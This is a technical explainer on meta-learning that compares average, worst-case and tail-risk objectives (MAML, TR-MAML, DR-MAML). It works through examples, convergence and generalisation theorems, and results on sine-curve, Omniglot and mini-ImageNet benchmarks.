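# Training meta-learners on the hardest tasks: worst-case adaptation risk and generalisation to unseen tasks

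## Tasks, adaptation and three ways to score a meta-learner

A meta-learner is a machine learning model that trains on many separate learning problems, called tasks, so that it can later learn a new one from very little data. A task might be fitting one curve, telling five handwritten characters apart, or controlling a robot of a given weight. Standard training minimises the average loss over tasks, but a meta-learner with a low average loss can still do very badly on a few of them. Since 2020, researchers have instead tried minimising the loss on the hardest task, or on the hardest fraction of tasks. Whether this is worth doing depends on which tasks the meta-learner will be given after training, and on how much average performance its users are willing to give up.

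### How a meta-learner adapts

A learner adapts to a task using a support set, a handful of labelled examples, and is scored on a query set of other examples from the same task. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) defines a task as a probability distribution over such pairs of sets, so a learner that is given the same task twice will usually see different examples each time.

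Much of the work on robustness builds on model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, the method of Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML learns a set of initial parameters, θ, and leaves the rest to ordinary gradient descent. Given the support set S of a new task, one gradient step produces the adapted parameters:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; S)

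Here L is the loss and η is the step size. The adaptation risk is L(θ′; Q), the loss of the adapted parameters on the query set Q. In each round of training, MAML draws a batch of tasks, takes a separate step from the same θ for each task, adds up the resulting query losses and shifts θ to lower the sum. The initial parameters may therefore be mediocre on every task, as long as one step makes them good. Because θ′ already contains a gradient, the exact update to θ requires second derivatives. Leaving these out made little difference to accuracy. On a five-way image task with one example per class, Finn and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy without them and 48.7% with them, and omitting them made the network computation about a third faster.

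The usual small test bed is a family of sine curves, where each task is one curve, y = a sin(x − b), with its own amplitude a and phase b. The learner sees a few points with x between −5 and 5 and has to predict the rest of the curve. Finn and colleagues drew amplitudes between 0.1 and 5 and phases between 0 and π, and trained a small network with one step of size 0.01 on ten points. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) extended the phases to 2π and scored learners that had seen 5 or 10 points. *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses the same version.

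The example shows why adaptation is necessary. At any given x, the average of a sin(x − b) over the full range of phases is zero, so the best single guess for all tasks is a flat line. When Finn and colleagues pretrained a network on all their curves together, it could not recover a new curve from a few points because the training targets had contradicted each other. The MAML network could, and when all the points lay in one half of the range, it still filled in the other half.

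The curves also differ greatly in difficulty. Averaged over phases, the flat line has a mean squared error of a²/2, which is 0.005 for the smallest amplitude and 12.5 for the largest. Collins and colleagues found that trained learners also do worse on curves with larger amplitudes, and that phase makes little difference.

### Average, worst case and tail

Write R(θ, τ) for the adaptation risk of a learner with parameters θ on a task τ, and p for the task distribution, the probabilities with which tasks turn up. There are then three common quantities to minimise:

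- expected risk: E[R(θ, τ)], with τ drawn from p
- worst-case risk: max R(θ, τ), over every task τ in a given set
- tail risk: E[R(θ, τ) | τ is among the hardest fraction ρ of tasks]

Standard meta-learning, including MAML, minimises expected risk. Collins and colleagues proposed minimising the worst-case risk for MAML, and Wang and colleagues proposed minimising the tail risk, also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). CVaR equals the expected risk when ρ = 1 and approaches the worst case as ρ shrinks. The tasks in the tail depend on θ, so they change as the learner improves.

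Suppose ten tasks are equally likely. After adaptation, learner A has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. Learner B has a loss of 0.9 on seven tasks and losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on the other three.

| Share of tasks counted, hardest first | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected risk) | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 1.10 |
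| 10% (worst-case risk) | 3.00 | 1.20 |

A is better on average, but B is much better in the worst case. The order flips when the share falls to about 81%, so in this example even a mild concern for the tail favours B. A suits somebody who faces a long run of tasks and can absorb an occasional failure, while B is the better choice if a loss of 3 means an injured patient. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with two driving policies, where the one with the higher average return does worse on the riskiest combinations of weather and traffic.

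The 50% row covers the five hardest of the ten tasks, which for B must include two of the seven tied at 0.9. Averaging every loss at or above that cut-off would include all ten tasks and give 0.96, the plain mean. The definition in Wang and colleagues instead counts only as much of the tied group as it takes to fill the share, which gives 1.02.

Even when safety is the concern, the worst case can be a poor objective because some tasks are hopeless. Greenberg and colleagues give the example of medical treatments in which a fatal outcome is sometimes unavoidable. If we add to the ten tasks an eleventh on which every possible learner has a loss of 5, both learners have a worst-case risk of 5 and the objective no longer distinguishes between them. The average over the three hardest tasks still does (3.33 for A, 2.43 for B). Wang and colleagues add that the worst case may be extremely rare, so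 that a learner built around it is needlessly conservative on all other tasks.

A worst-case figure also depends on what counts as one task. Collins and colleagues divided the amplitude range into 490 slices of width 0.01 and treated each slice as a task. Their worst-task error is therefore an average over many curves of nearly the same amplitude, with all phases and many random draws of points. The error on a single curve could be much higher if all five support points fell in one small part of the input range.

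Papers also define the tail level α in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues use α for the share of tasks left out, as do Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, so α = 0.7 means the worst 30% of tasks and α = 0 means the plain average. Greenberg and colleagues use α for the share kept, as do Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, so the plain average is α = 1. Misreading α = 0.7 as the share kept would give learner A a tail risk of 1.09 instead of 2. The original MAML paper also uses α for the size of the gradient step.

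### What "unseen" can mean

Meta-learning papers regularly promise good performance on unseen tasks, meaning tasks that did not occur in training. The phrase covers three quite different situations.

The mildest kind of unseen task is a new draw from the training distribution. A learner trained on curves with amplitudes spread evenly between 0.1 and 5 will almost never get exactly the same curve again, but it has trained on many similar ones. Expected risk is the natural score here, and the main concern is overfitting to the tasks and examples sampled in training.

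The test tasks may also come from a reweighted version of the training distribution, with the same kinds of task in different proportions. Tall curves, for example, might be rare in training but common in use. This is the case in which worst-case and tail objectives offer a real guarantee, as the ten tasks illustrate. If the hardest task makes up 30% of the test tasks instead of 10%, and the other nine share the remaining 70% equally, A's expected loss rises from 0.83 to 1.31, while B's rises only from 0.96 to 1.01. Assuming the same task is hardest for both, B has the lower expected loss once that task's share exceeds about 16%.

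The general rule comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest expected loss over a set of allowed distributions. For N equally likely items, Levy and colleagues write tail risk as the largest weighted average loss possible when the weights sum to one and none is greater than 1/(ρN). With ten tasks and ρ = 0.3, for the worst 30%, the cap is one third. The average is largest when each of the three hardest tasks has a weight of one third, so the tail risk is the average loss on those three tasks. So under any mix of these ten tasks in which no task's weight exceeds a third, A's expected loss is at most 2 and B's at most 1.1. Without the cap, the bound becomes the worst-case risk, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. This is also why Collins and colleagues can treat the hardest task and the worst possible mix of tasks as the same problem.

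This guarantee is weak when the tail risk is high. A tail risk of 2 gives a guarantee of 2, which may be useless. The guarantee also applies to the true losses on the tasks, whereas training uses estimates from a limited number of examples, and these estimates are least reliable for rare tasks.

Reweighting cannot bring a task into the objective if it lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of tasks that training could have produced. A curve of amplitude 8 is outside the support if training stopped at 5. Reweighting multiplies each task's probability by some factor, so the new curve's probability stays at zero. Two learners could have identical losses on all ten training tasks, and so identical expected, tail and worst-case risks, and still differ by an arbitrarily large amount on an eleventh.

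Such a task can look ordinary. In one experiment, Collins and colleagues trained on amplitudes from 0.1 to 1.05 and from 4.95 to 5, then tested on the whole range. A curve of amplitude 3 lies between the two groups, but training could never have produced it. Their generalisation theorem covers new tasks that are mixtures of training tasks, but each draw from a mixture of short and tall curves is either short or tall. The theorem therefore doesn't cover amplitude 3, and the learner's performance there has to be measured.

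A little more can be proved if the new task resembles the training tasks. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) bounds the gap between a learner's loss on a new task and its average loss on the training tasks. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the new task's data distribution and those of the training tasks. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. If the new task is known to lie closer to some training tasks than to others, giving those more weight in training tightens the bound. This supports weighting tasks by resemblance, whereas worst-case and tail objectives weight them by difficulty. The two approaches agree when the new task resembles the hard training tasks, but when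 it resembles the easy ones, extra weight on hard tasks can loosen the bound.

Fallah and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, but the losses of neural networks are not strongly convex. The distance can also fail to distinguish small differences between tasks from large ones. Two different sine curves cross at only a few points, so if each exact curve is a task, the distance between any two is 1. The bound for amplitude 5.01 is then as weak as the bound for amplitude 50, and both exceed the largest loss possible under the theorem's assumptions.

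In experiments, Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, found that MAML performed better on tasks outside the training distribution than recurrent networks that read in the whole support set. This result concerns one way of adapting, not the choice of training tasks, and it does not guarantee performance on any particular new task.

This distinction matters for reading published results because benchmark descriptions often leave the kind of unseen task unclear. The image benchmark mini-ImageNet has 64 classes for training and builds its test tasks from different classes. Setlur and colleagues show that these test tasks lie outside the support of the training distribution, although many papers treat them as fresh draws from it because the classes were split at random. A task here is a set of five classes, so splitting the classes at random does not split the tasks at random.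 If the thousands of training tasks and the test tasks had all come from one common pool, the training tasks would almost certainly have covered either far more than 64 classes or some of the test classes as well.

How the test tasks are chosen can change which method scores higher. In one comparison by Setlur and colleagues, each task was to recognise shoes with a particular pair of attributes, and the test tasks were fresh draws. Prototypical networks, which assign an image to the class with the nearest average, reached 88.4% accuracy, against 87.8% for a method that fits a support vector machine to each task. On mini-ImageNet, the support vector machine method scored higher, with 77.7% against 76.2%. Both gaps are small but exceed the reported margins of error. A claim that a method "generalises to unseen tasks" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the test tasks were chosen.

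### Hard tasks are not corrupted data

"Robust" has an older meaning in machine learning that is easily confused with this one. A learner may be robust to damaged data, meaning noisy inputs, wrong labels, or small changes that an attacker has chosen to cause errors. Lv and colleagues distinguish robustness to damaged data or perturbed model parameters from robustness over the task distribution.

In the sine-curve example, shifting one of the five support points up by 3 corrupts the data but leaves the curve to fit unchanged. A tall curve with five accurate points, however, is a hard task even though its data are clean. Robustness to corrupted inputs is measured by taking the maximum over changes to S within each task, and may still be averaged over tasks. Worst-case risk is the maximum over τ, with the data left unchanged. Success at one therefore does not imply success at the other.

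The two aims can conflict. A task with wrong labels in its query set tends to have a high loss however well the learner adapts. An objective that gives more weight to high-loss tasks will then push training towards the least reliable data, because difficult tasks and mislabelled tasks cannot be distinguished by their loss alone.

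## Minimising the loss on the hardest training task

Collins and colleagues developed Task-Robust MAML (TR-MAML), a worst-case version of MAML. It keeps the same adaptation step and changes only how much each task counts towards the training loss.

A task in their set-up is a family of similar learning problems, such as all sine curves with amplitudes between 4.95 and 4.96. Each problem in the family, with its own support and query set, is an instance of the task. Suppose there are n training tasks, with mᵢ instances of task i and m instances in total. Let Fᵢ(θ) be the average query loss after adaptation over the instances of task i. MAML minimises the average over all instances:

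Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) Fᵢ(θ)

A task with many instances therefore counts for more than a task with few. TR-MAML instead minimises the largest of the n losses:

maxᵢ Fᵢ(θ)

This maximum depends on one task at a time and can jump from one task to another as θ changes, which makes it awkward to train on. Collins and colleagues replace it with a maximum over weightings of the tasks:

min over θ of max over p of Σᵢ pᵢ Fᵢ(θ)

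Here p can be any list of n non-negative weights that sum to one. The two problems are equivalent because the worst weighting puts all the weight on the hardest task. The second form has the advantage of letting the weights change gradually during training.

The best task weights are often spread over several tasks. Suppose a learner has a single parameter θ and two tasks, with losses F₁ = θ² and F₂ = (θ − 2)² + 1. The plain average is lowest at θ = 1, where the losses are 1 and 2. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 1.25, where both losses are about 1.56, so the average rises slightly from 1.5. The same θ also minimises a weighted average with weights of 0.375 and 0.625. Training on that weighted average would therefore give the same result, but nobody knows the right weights in advance.

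### Descent on the parameters, ascent on the weights

TR-MAML looks for the parameters and the weights together. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Draw C of the n tasks, each with the same probability, and one instance of each.
2. Take a gradient step from θ on each support set and measure the loss on the query set.
3. Move θ to lower the sum of these query losses, each multiplied by the current weight of its task.
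4. Raise the weight of each drawn task in proportion to its query loss, then adjust all the weights so that they sum to one again.

The adjustment in step 4 subtracts the same amount from every weight and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose three tasks each have a weight of 1/3 and losses of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. The weights first rise to 0.63, 0.43 and 0.38, which sum to about 1.45. Subtracting 0.15 from each leaves 0.48, 0.28 and 0.23, so only the first task, whose loss is above average, gains weight. When a batch contains only some of the tasks, the algorithm scales both updates by n/C so that they are correct on average.

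The weights do not affect which tasks enter a batch, so an easy task whose weight has fallen to zero still uses computation even though it no longer affects θ. Updating the weights adds little work, and Collins and colleagues found no significant difference in running time between the two methods.

However, the method needs a manageable number of tasks. Collins and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, has 1,200 training characters in its usual split, which form about 2 × 10¹³ different sets of five. Keeping a weight for each set is impossible, so someone has to group the sets into families. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper noted that this grouping becomes another setting to tune.

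For sine learners with five support points, the paper's appendix gives a step size of 0.0001 for the task weights, but the commands that Collins and colleagues published with their code use 0.00001. Under the update rule above, a task whose loss stays 2 above the average gains about 0.2 in weight over 1,000 rounds with the larger step size and over 10,000 rounds with the smaller one. Training lasted 70,000 rounds, which was long enough for the weights to concentrate on hard tasks with either step size.

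### How fast training converges

The convergence theorems assume that the losses are bounded, change at a limited rate as the parameters change, and never have too negative a curvature. If every Fᵢ is also convex, TR-MAML brings the expected worst-case loss within ε of the lowest possible value after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε². This is the best possible rate for this type of problem. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all rounds.

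The loss must be convex after adaptation, and convexity before adaptation does not guarantee this. For example, 1/θ is convex for positive θ, but after one gradient step of size η it becomes θ²/(θ³ + η), which is not convex because it rises from zero and then falls. Collins and colleagues show that the loss stays convex after adaptation if it is strongly convex beforehand and η is small enough.

Even if the losses were convex, the theorem's guarantee would be weak for a training run as short as the paper's. The sine experiment used 100 training tasks and batches of 25. With these numbers, the part of the error bound that comes from the weights alone is still about a quarter of the largest possible loss after 70,000 rounds.

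The result is weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. It also assumes that the first and second derivatives of the loss change smoothly. After a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁵, on average, the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to θ is within ε of zero and the weights are within ε of the worst possible ones for that θ. Halving ε now takes 32 times as much computation, and one reviewer of the paper by Collins and colleagues called this rate far from practical. A much better solution may also exist elsewhere, since a gradient near zero only means that small changes to θ would not help much.

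The experiments depart from the theorems' assumptions in two ways. The sine network uses rectified linear units, which break the smoothness assumption because they have a kink at zero. The experiments also update θ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, whereas the theorems assume plain gradient steps.

### What the theory guarantees on new tasks

The generalisation theorem concerns a new task that is a mixture of the training tasks. Each instance of the new task comes from training task i with probability qᵢ.

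The proof begins with the training tasks themselves. Fᵢ(θ) is an average over mᵢ instances, so the true loss on task i may be higher. A standard result limits the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss on every task i exceeds Fᵢ(θ) by no more than

gᵢ = 2ℜᵢ + B √(log(n/δ) / 2mᵢ)

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ℜᵢ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the model could fit pure noise in mᵢ instances. Because each instance of the new task comes from one of the training tasks, the true loss on the new task is the average of their true losses, weighted by qᵢ. For the parameters θ* that minimise the worst-case training loss, this gives

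loss on new task ≤ Σᵢ qᵢ Fᵢ(θ*) + Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ ≤ maxᵢ Fᵢ(θ*) + Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ

The printed theorem does not make clear that the sum over tasks includes the gᵢ terms, but the proof requires them to be included. The same inequality holds for a learner trained with MAML, with that learner's own worst training loss in place of maxᵢ Fᵢ(θ*). The advantage of TR-MAML is that it aims to minimise this term.

The gᵢ terms can be large for rare tasks. With 100 tasks and 95% confidence, the square-root part is about 6% of B for a task with 1,000 instances, but 44% of B for a task with 20. The Rademacher part is added to this, and one reviewer objected that the paper never gives its size.

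The bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only mixtures of the training tasks. A sine curve of amplitude 3 is the point-by-point average of two curves of amplitude 1 and 5 with the same phase, but it is not a mixture of them, because a mixture takes each data point from one curve or the other. In the sine experiment, 390 of the 490 test tasks have amplitudes missing from training, and the theorem covers none of them. It also doesn't cover the image tests, which use new alphabets or new classes of object.

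Fallah and colleagues prove comparable results for ordinary MAML, assuming strong convexity. Their first bound is for recurring tasks, where a training task chosen at random comes back with fresh data. With n tasks and k examples per task, the expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable average loss by an amount of order 1/(nk) if support sets are small, so more tasks help even when each has few examples. In the bound for TR-MAML, the uncertainty about a task depends mainly on that task's own instances, because a low average loss on other tasks does not guarantee a low loss on the hardest one. Strong convexity also accounts for part of the difference in how fast the two bounds shrink. The recurring-task bound applies to the average loss, so a learner can satisfy it and still do badly on the hardest task.

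Their second bound is the one described earlier for unseen tasks, which may lie outside every mixture. Let P be the data distribution of the new task, Pᵢ that of training task i, and P̄ the equal mixture of all the Pᵢ. If d is the total variation distance and G the largest possible gradient, then for any θ

loss on new task ≤ average training-task loss + (4ηG²/n) Σᵢ d(P, Pᵢ) + (B + 2ηG²) d(P, P̄)

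The terms containing the step size η account for the adaptation step and vanish if the learner does not adapt. The number of support examples does not appear in the bound. This bound does apply to a curve of amplitude 3, but it is too loose to be useful because exact sine curves are all at the maximum distance from one another. Neither theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for most of the tasks on which Collins and colleagues tested their method, so the case for the method on those tasks depends on the measurements.

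### Sine curves: mostly easy, a few hard

In the sine experiment, Collins and colleagues trained on 95 easy tasks with small amplitudes and 5 hard tasks with amplitudes close to 5. They tested on all 490 slices. MAML and TR-MAML both drew amplitudes evenly from the two training ranges, so any difference in the results comes from the changing weights. The table gives mean squared errors with 95% confidence intervals.

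| Error across test tasks | MAML, 5 support points | TR-MAML, 5 support points | MAML, 10 support points | TR-MAML, 10 support points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.02 ± 0.10 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Worst task | 3.89 ± 0.83 | 2.82 ± 0.35 | 2.57 ± 0.70 | 1.68 ± 0.43 |
| Standard deviation | 0.88 ± 0.14 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |

With five support points, the worst error fell by 28% and the mean error rose by 7%. With ten, the worst error fell by 35% and the mean rose by 17%. The intervals for the worst task overlap slightly in both cases. The worst-task error is also noisy, because the 5,000 test curves provide only about ten per task, and the highest of 490 rough estimates will be high partly by chance. The clearest result is that the standard deviation halved, with intervals that are well apart. TR-MAML made performance much more even across amplitudes,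 including the many it had never trained on.

The test favours any method that gives more weight to tall curves. The average amplitude was about 0.8 in training and 2.55 in testing, so giving tall curves more weight brings the training mix closer to the test mix. The experiment compares adversarial weights only with equal weights. A fixed rule, such as counting each tall curve ten times, might have achieved much of the same improvement, and it would be a more demanding comparison for someone who already knows which tasks are hard.

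### Alphabets: rare tasks and a missing control

Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. Collins and colleagues treated each alphabet as a task, using 25 for training, 5 for validation and 20 for testing. In each instance of a task, the learner sees one or five drawings of each of several characters from that alphabet and has to recognise new drawings of them.

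Large alphabets provide far more of these problems than small ones. An alphabet of 50 characters contains about 40 times as many sets of five as an alphabet of 25. For sets of 20 characters, the ratio is almost 900 million. MAML drew alphabets in proportion to the number of possible sets, so in the 20-character experiments it trained almost entirely on the largest alphabets. TR-MAML drew every alphabet equally often.

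The table gives accuracies in per cent, with MAML first and TR-MAML second. The weighted training accuracy counts each alphabet in proportion to its number of sets. MAML is designed to maximise this average.

| Characters, drawings of each | Training, weighted | Training, worst alphabet | Test, mean | Test, worst alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 | 98.4 / 97.4 | 82.4 / 95.0 | 93.5 / 93.1 | 82.5 / 85.3 |
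| 10, 5 | 99.1 / 98.5 | 70.1 / 96.2 | 92.1 / 93.8 | 82.9 / 87.7 |
| 20, 1 | 99.2 / 92.2 | 33.9 / 82.4 | 67.6 / 74.3 | 49.7 / 58.4 |
| 20, 5 | 99.7 / 98.5 | 50.3 / 94.6 | 80.0 / 87.6 | 67.9 / 78.2 |

In the hardest setting, with 20 characters and one drawing of each, TR-MAML's weighted training accuracy was 7 points lower than MAML's, but its accuracy on new alphabets was 6.7 points higher on average and 8.7 points higher on the worst alphabet. With ten characters and one drawing of each, TR-MAML's mean test accuracy was 83.6%, below MAML's 85.9%. The preprint describes mean test accuracy as counting all alphabets equally, while the published version labels the same figures as weighted, so it is unclear how much the larger test alphabets contribute.

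The two methods differ here in both the weights and the way they draw alphabets, and the results do not separate the effects of these differences. Running MAML with evenly drawn alphabets would separate them. A reviewer asked for a comparison of this kind, but the preprint's appendix adds only the ten-character results and the training settings. The control would have been easy to run, because TR-MAML starts with equal weights and setting the weights' step size to zero turns it into MAML with even sampling.

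Much of the improvement seems to come from sampling tasks evenly. In the sine experiment, where both methods drew the same tasks, the adversarial weights did not improve the average. On Omniglot, the average improved most with 20 characters, where MAML's sampling was most uneven. The weights also moved slowly. With the step size used for 20 characters, an alphabet whose loss stayed 0.1 above the average for all 60,000 rounds would have gone from a weight of 0.04 to about 0.10. That increase is proportionally small compared with the effect of even sampling, which took some alphabets from almost absent to a twenty-fifth of the training data.

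The mini-ImageNet experiment in Collins and colleagues raises the same doubt. They randomly divided the 64 training classes into eight groups of 6 to 10 classes and treated each group as a task. The smallest group contains 6 possible sets of five classes and the largest contains 252. If MAML again drew sets in proportion, the largest group made up 38% of its training and the smallest less than 1%. Since the groups were random, none should be especially difficult, and MAML's worst training group was probably rare. TR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst training group from 48.0% to 60.7%, while weighted training accuracy fell from 70.1% to 63.2%. On new classes, the mean rose from 46.6% to 48.5% and the worst of four groups from 44.7% to 45.9%, although the intervals for the worst group overlap. The grouping also limits training to 664 sets of five classes, out of about 7.6 million that the 64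 classes could form.

Ponti, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison in language processing. In *Minimax and Neyman–Pearson Meta-Learning for Outlier Languages*, they treated each language as a task and compared learned adversarial weights with MAML that weights every training language equally. They tested part-of-speech tagging in 14 languages and question answering in 8, many from families that are rare or absent in standard training data. The adversarial weights gave modest but consistent gains on average, but results for the worst language were mixed. An objective aimed at the worst training language therefore did not reliably help the worst new one, which fits the limits of the mixture theorem.

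### One bad task can take over

The most serious criticism of TR-MAML is that a single task can determine the outcome. A reviewer of the paper by Collins and colleagues called the objective "brittle" rather than robust, because one outlier or impossibly hard task would make it pointless. Even without an attacker, differences between tasks in the lowest achievable error are enough to cause this problem, and they arise whenever some tasks have noisier data.

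In the two-task example, suppose the second task becomes noisier, so that its loss is (θ − 2)² + 5 instead of (θ − 2)² + 1. The extra 4 is the same for every θ, so the plain average is still lowest at θ = 1, with losses of 1 and 6. The worst case is now lowest at θ = 2, with losses of 4 and 5, and all the weight is on the noisy task. Moving from θ = 1 to θ = 2 quadruples the loss on the first task, which the learner could do well, and only slightly reduces the loss on the second, which it will always do badly. The average loss rises from 3.5 to 4.5.

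Performance on easy tasks can suffer even when no task is noisy. Another reviewer pointed out that once the loss on an easy task falls below the loss on a hard one, reducing it further does not improve the objective. The area chair for the paper by Collins and colleagues made a similar point and asked for a discussion of settings where taking the maximum might not have the desired effect.

TR-MAML does not favour a task with 20,000 instances over a rare one with 20, but the smaller sample may make the rare task look much harder than it is. Training then puts more weight on those 20 instances, and the learner may overfit to them.

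In the published version, Collins and colleagues accept that average performance may suffer if some tasks are "sufficiently outlying", and that their method is not robust to adversarial tasks. They suggest minimising the worst loss among the share of tasks known to be sound, but leave the analysis to later work. This would require a good estimate of that share, and a legitimate task that the model cannot learn could still dominate the objective if it stayed in the set.

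Ponti and colleagues also tried a compromise, Neyman–Pearson MAML, which minimises the average loss while requiring that no language's loss exceed a threshold r. Each language has an extra weight that grows while its loss is above r and shrinks towards zero once its loss falls below r. If every language can meet the threshold, the learner goes back to improving the average and no longer accepts higher losses on the easy languages for small gains on the hardest. If one language cannot meet it, its extra weight keeps growing and the original problem returns, so the method depends on choosing a threshold that every task can reach. Tail risk avoids this by capping the weight of any single task. Replacing the loss with regret, the loss above the best achievable on each task, would remove the constant 5 from the example and bring θ back to 1.

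## Minimising the average loss over the worst fraction of tasks

Wang and colleagues' distributionally robust MAML (DR-MAML) trains on a group of hard tasks instead of the single hardest one. It minimises the tail risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of tasks. They set ρ to 30% for sine curves and 50% for images. An impossible task still gets the maximum weight allowed for a single task.

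### A threshold and a cap

Tail risk is awkward to minimise directly because the tasks in the tail change whenever θ changes. DR-MAML relies on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 for financial risk, which replaces the changing set of tasks with a single number, the threshold ξ:

tail risk = min over ξ of ( ξ + E[max(R(θ, τ) − ξ, 0)] / ρ )

The expectation now covers the whole task distribution, so ordinary sampling can estimate it. Each task adds only the amount by which its loss exceeds ξ, or zero if its loss is below ξ. The best ξ is the value-at-risk, the loss that separates the hardest fraction ρ of tasks from the rest. Raising ξ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of tasks with losses above ξ, divided by ρ. These changes cancel when that share is exactly ρ.

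With a threshold of ξ = 0.5, three of learner A's ten tasks have losses above the threshold, by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the average excess over all ten is 0.45. For the worst 30% of tasks, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.45/0.3 = 2, which is the average of the three largest losses, 1, 2 and 3. Every threshold between 0.5 and 1 gives the same answer. A threshold of 0 gives 2.77 and a threshold of 2 gives 2.33. With a poorly chosen threshold, the formula can overestimate the average loss over the worst tasks, but it never underestimates it.

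The formula also gives a short proof that tail risk is the worst case over capped reweightings, for any task distribution and not only for equally likely tasks. Suppose a reweighting multiplies each task's probability by a factor w between 0 and 1/ρ, and these factors average one so that the probabilities still sum to one. Then for any threshold

E[w R] = ξ + E[w (R − ξ)] ≤ ξ + E[max(R − ξ, 0)] / ρ

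The inequality holds because ignoring the tasks with loss below ξ and raising w to its cap on the others can only increase the total. So no allowed reweighting has an expected loss above the tail risk. Setting w = 1/ρ in the tail and w = 0 elsewhere gives an expected loss equal to the tail risk. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, where α is the share of tasks left out, the cap is 1/(1 − α).

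The cap also explains the two limits of tail risk, since it allows no reweighting when ρ = 1 and disappears as ρ approaches 0. The choice of ρ therefore sets how far the mix of tasks can differ from the training mix. A kind of task that makes up 5% of training can count for at most 17% of the objective when ρ is 30%, and at most 10% when ρ is 50%.

### Keeping the hardest tasks in each batch

DR-MAML repeats four steps:

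1. Draw a batch of tasks and adapt to each of them, as MAML does.
2. Measure the query losses and use their quantile within the batch as ξ.
3. Keep the tasks above ξ, which are the hardest fraction ρ of the batch.
4. Move θ to lower the average query loss of the tasks kept.

Unlike TR-MAML, the method stores no weight for each task, so nobody has to group the tasks into families first. The loss function that Wang and colleagues published rounds down the number of tasks it keeps: 15 of 50 for sine curves with five support points, 7 of 25 with ten points, 8 of 16 on Omniglot and 2 of 4 on mini-ImageNet. The learner still has to adapt to the other tasks before discarding them, which later methods try to avoid.

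A small batch gives a poor estimate of the threshold. In 31% of batches of four, fewer than two tasks come from the hardest half of all tasks, so the two hardest in the batch include at least one easier task. If learner A drew four of its ten tasks at random, with repeats allowed, the two hardest would have an average loss of 1.32 over many batches, compared with a true tail risk of 1.38. Small batches therefore pull the objective towards the plain average.

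Wang and colleagues prove that if the threshold ξ is wrong by at most δ, the formula overstates the tail risk by less than δ(1 + ρ)/ρ. This is 4.3δ for the worst 30% of tasks and 11δ for the worst 10%. The bound is somewhat loose, because the overstatement is at most δ when ξ is too high by δ, and at most δ(1 − ρ)/ρ when ξ is too low by δ, which is 2.3δ for the worst 30%. Under either bound, a narrower tail needs a more accurate threshold, and it also leaves fewer tasks in each batch from which to estimate one.

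Their convergence theorem is harder to apply. It guarantees that the tail risk falls at every step until training reaches a local optimum, provided that the error in the estimated quantile ξ never exceeds λ/(βρ²), where λ is the learning rate, β is the highest probability density of the task losses and ρ is the fraction of tasks in the tail. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the worst 30% of tasks, this limit is 0.011/β. A quantile estimated from 50 tasks has a standard error of at least 0.065/β, about six times the limit. Reducing even the standard error to the limit would take a batch of about 1,700 tasks. The proof also has a gap, because it derives the limit as a necessary condition for improvement, but the theorem needs a sufficient one.

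### Sine curves

Wang and colleagues reused the sine benchmark from the TR-MAML study, with mostly short curves in training and all amplitudes in testing. They also tried a different way of emphasising hard tasks, taken from group DRO, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It gives each task in the batch a weight proportional to exp(loss/c), where c is a constant. Every task gets some weight, and the weights are not capped. If c is 1, learner A's hardest task gets 50% of the weight and its seven easiest share 24%. DR-MAML would give a third to each of the three hardest and nothing to the rest.

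The table shows mean squared errors over the 490 test tasks.

| Method | Mean, 5 points | Worst task | Worst 30% | Mean, 10 points | Worst task | Worst 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-MAML | 1.09 | 2.82 | 1.79 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| DR-MAML | 0.89 | 2.91 | 1.76 | 0.54 | 1.70 | 0.96 |
| Group DRO weights | 0.91 | 3.57 | 1.83 | 0.61 | 1.90 | 1.13 |

DR-MAML had lower mean and worst-task errors than MAML had in the TR-MAML study, with both five and ten points. It nearly matched TR-MAML on the worst task and had a much lower mean error. Its advantage over TR-MAML in the tail was clear only with ten points.

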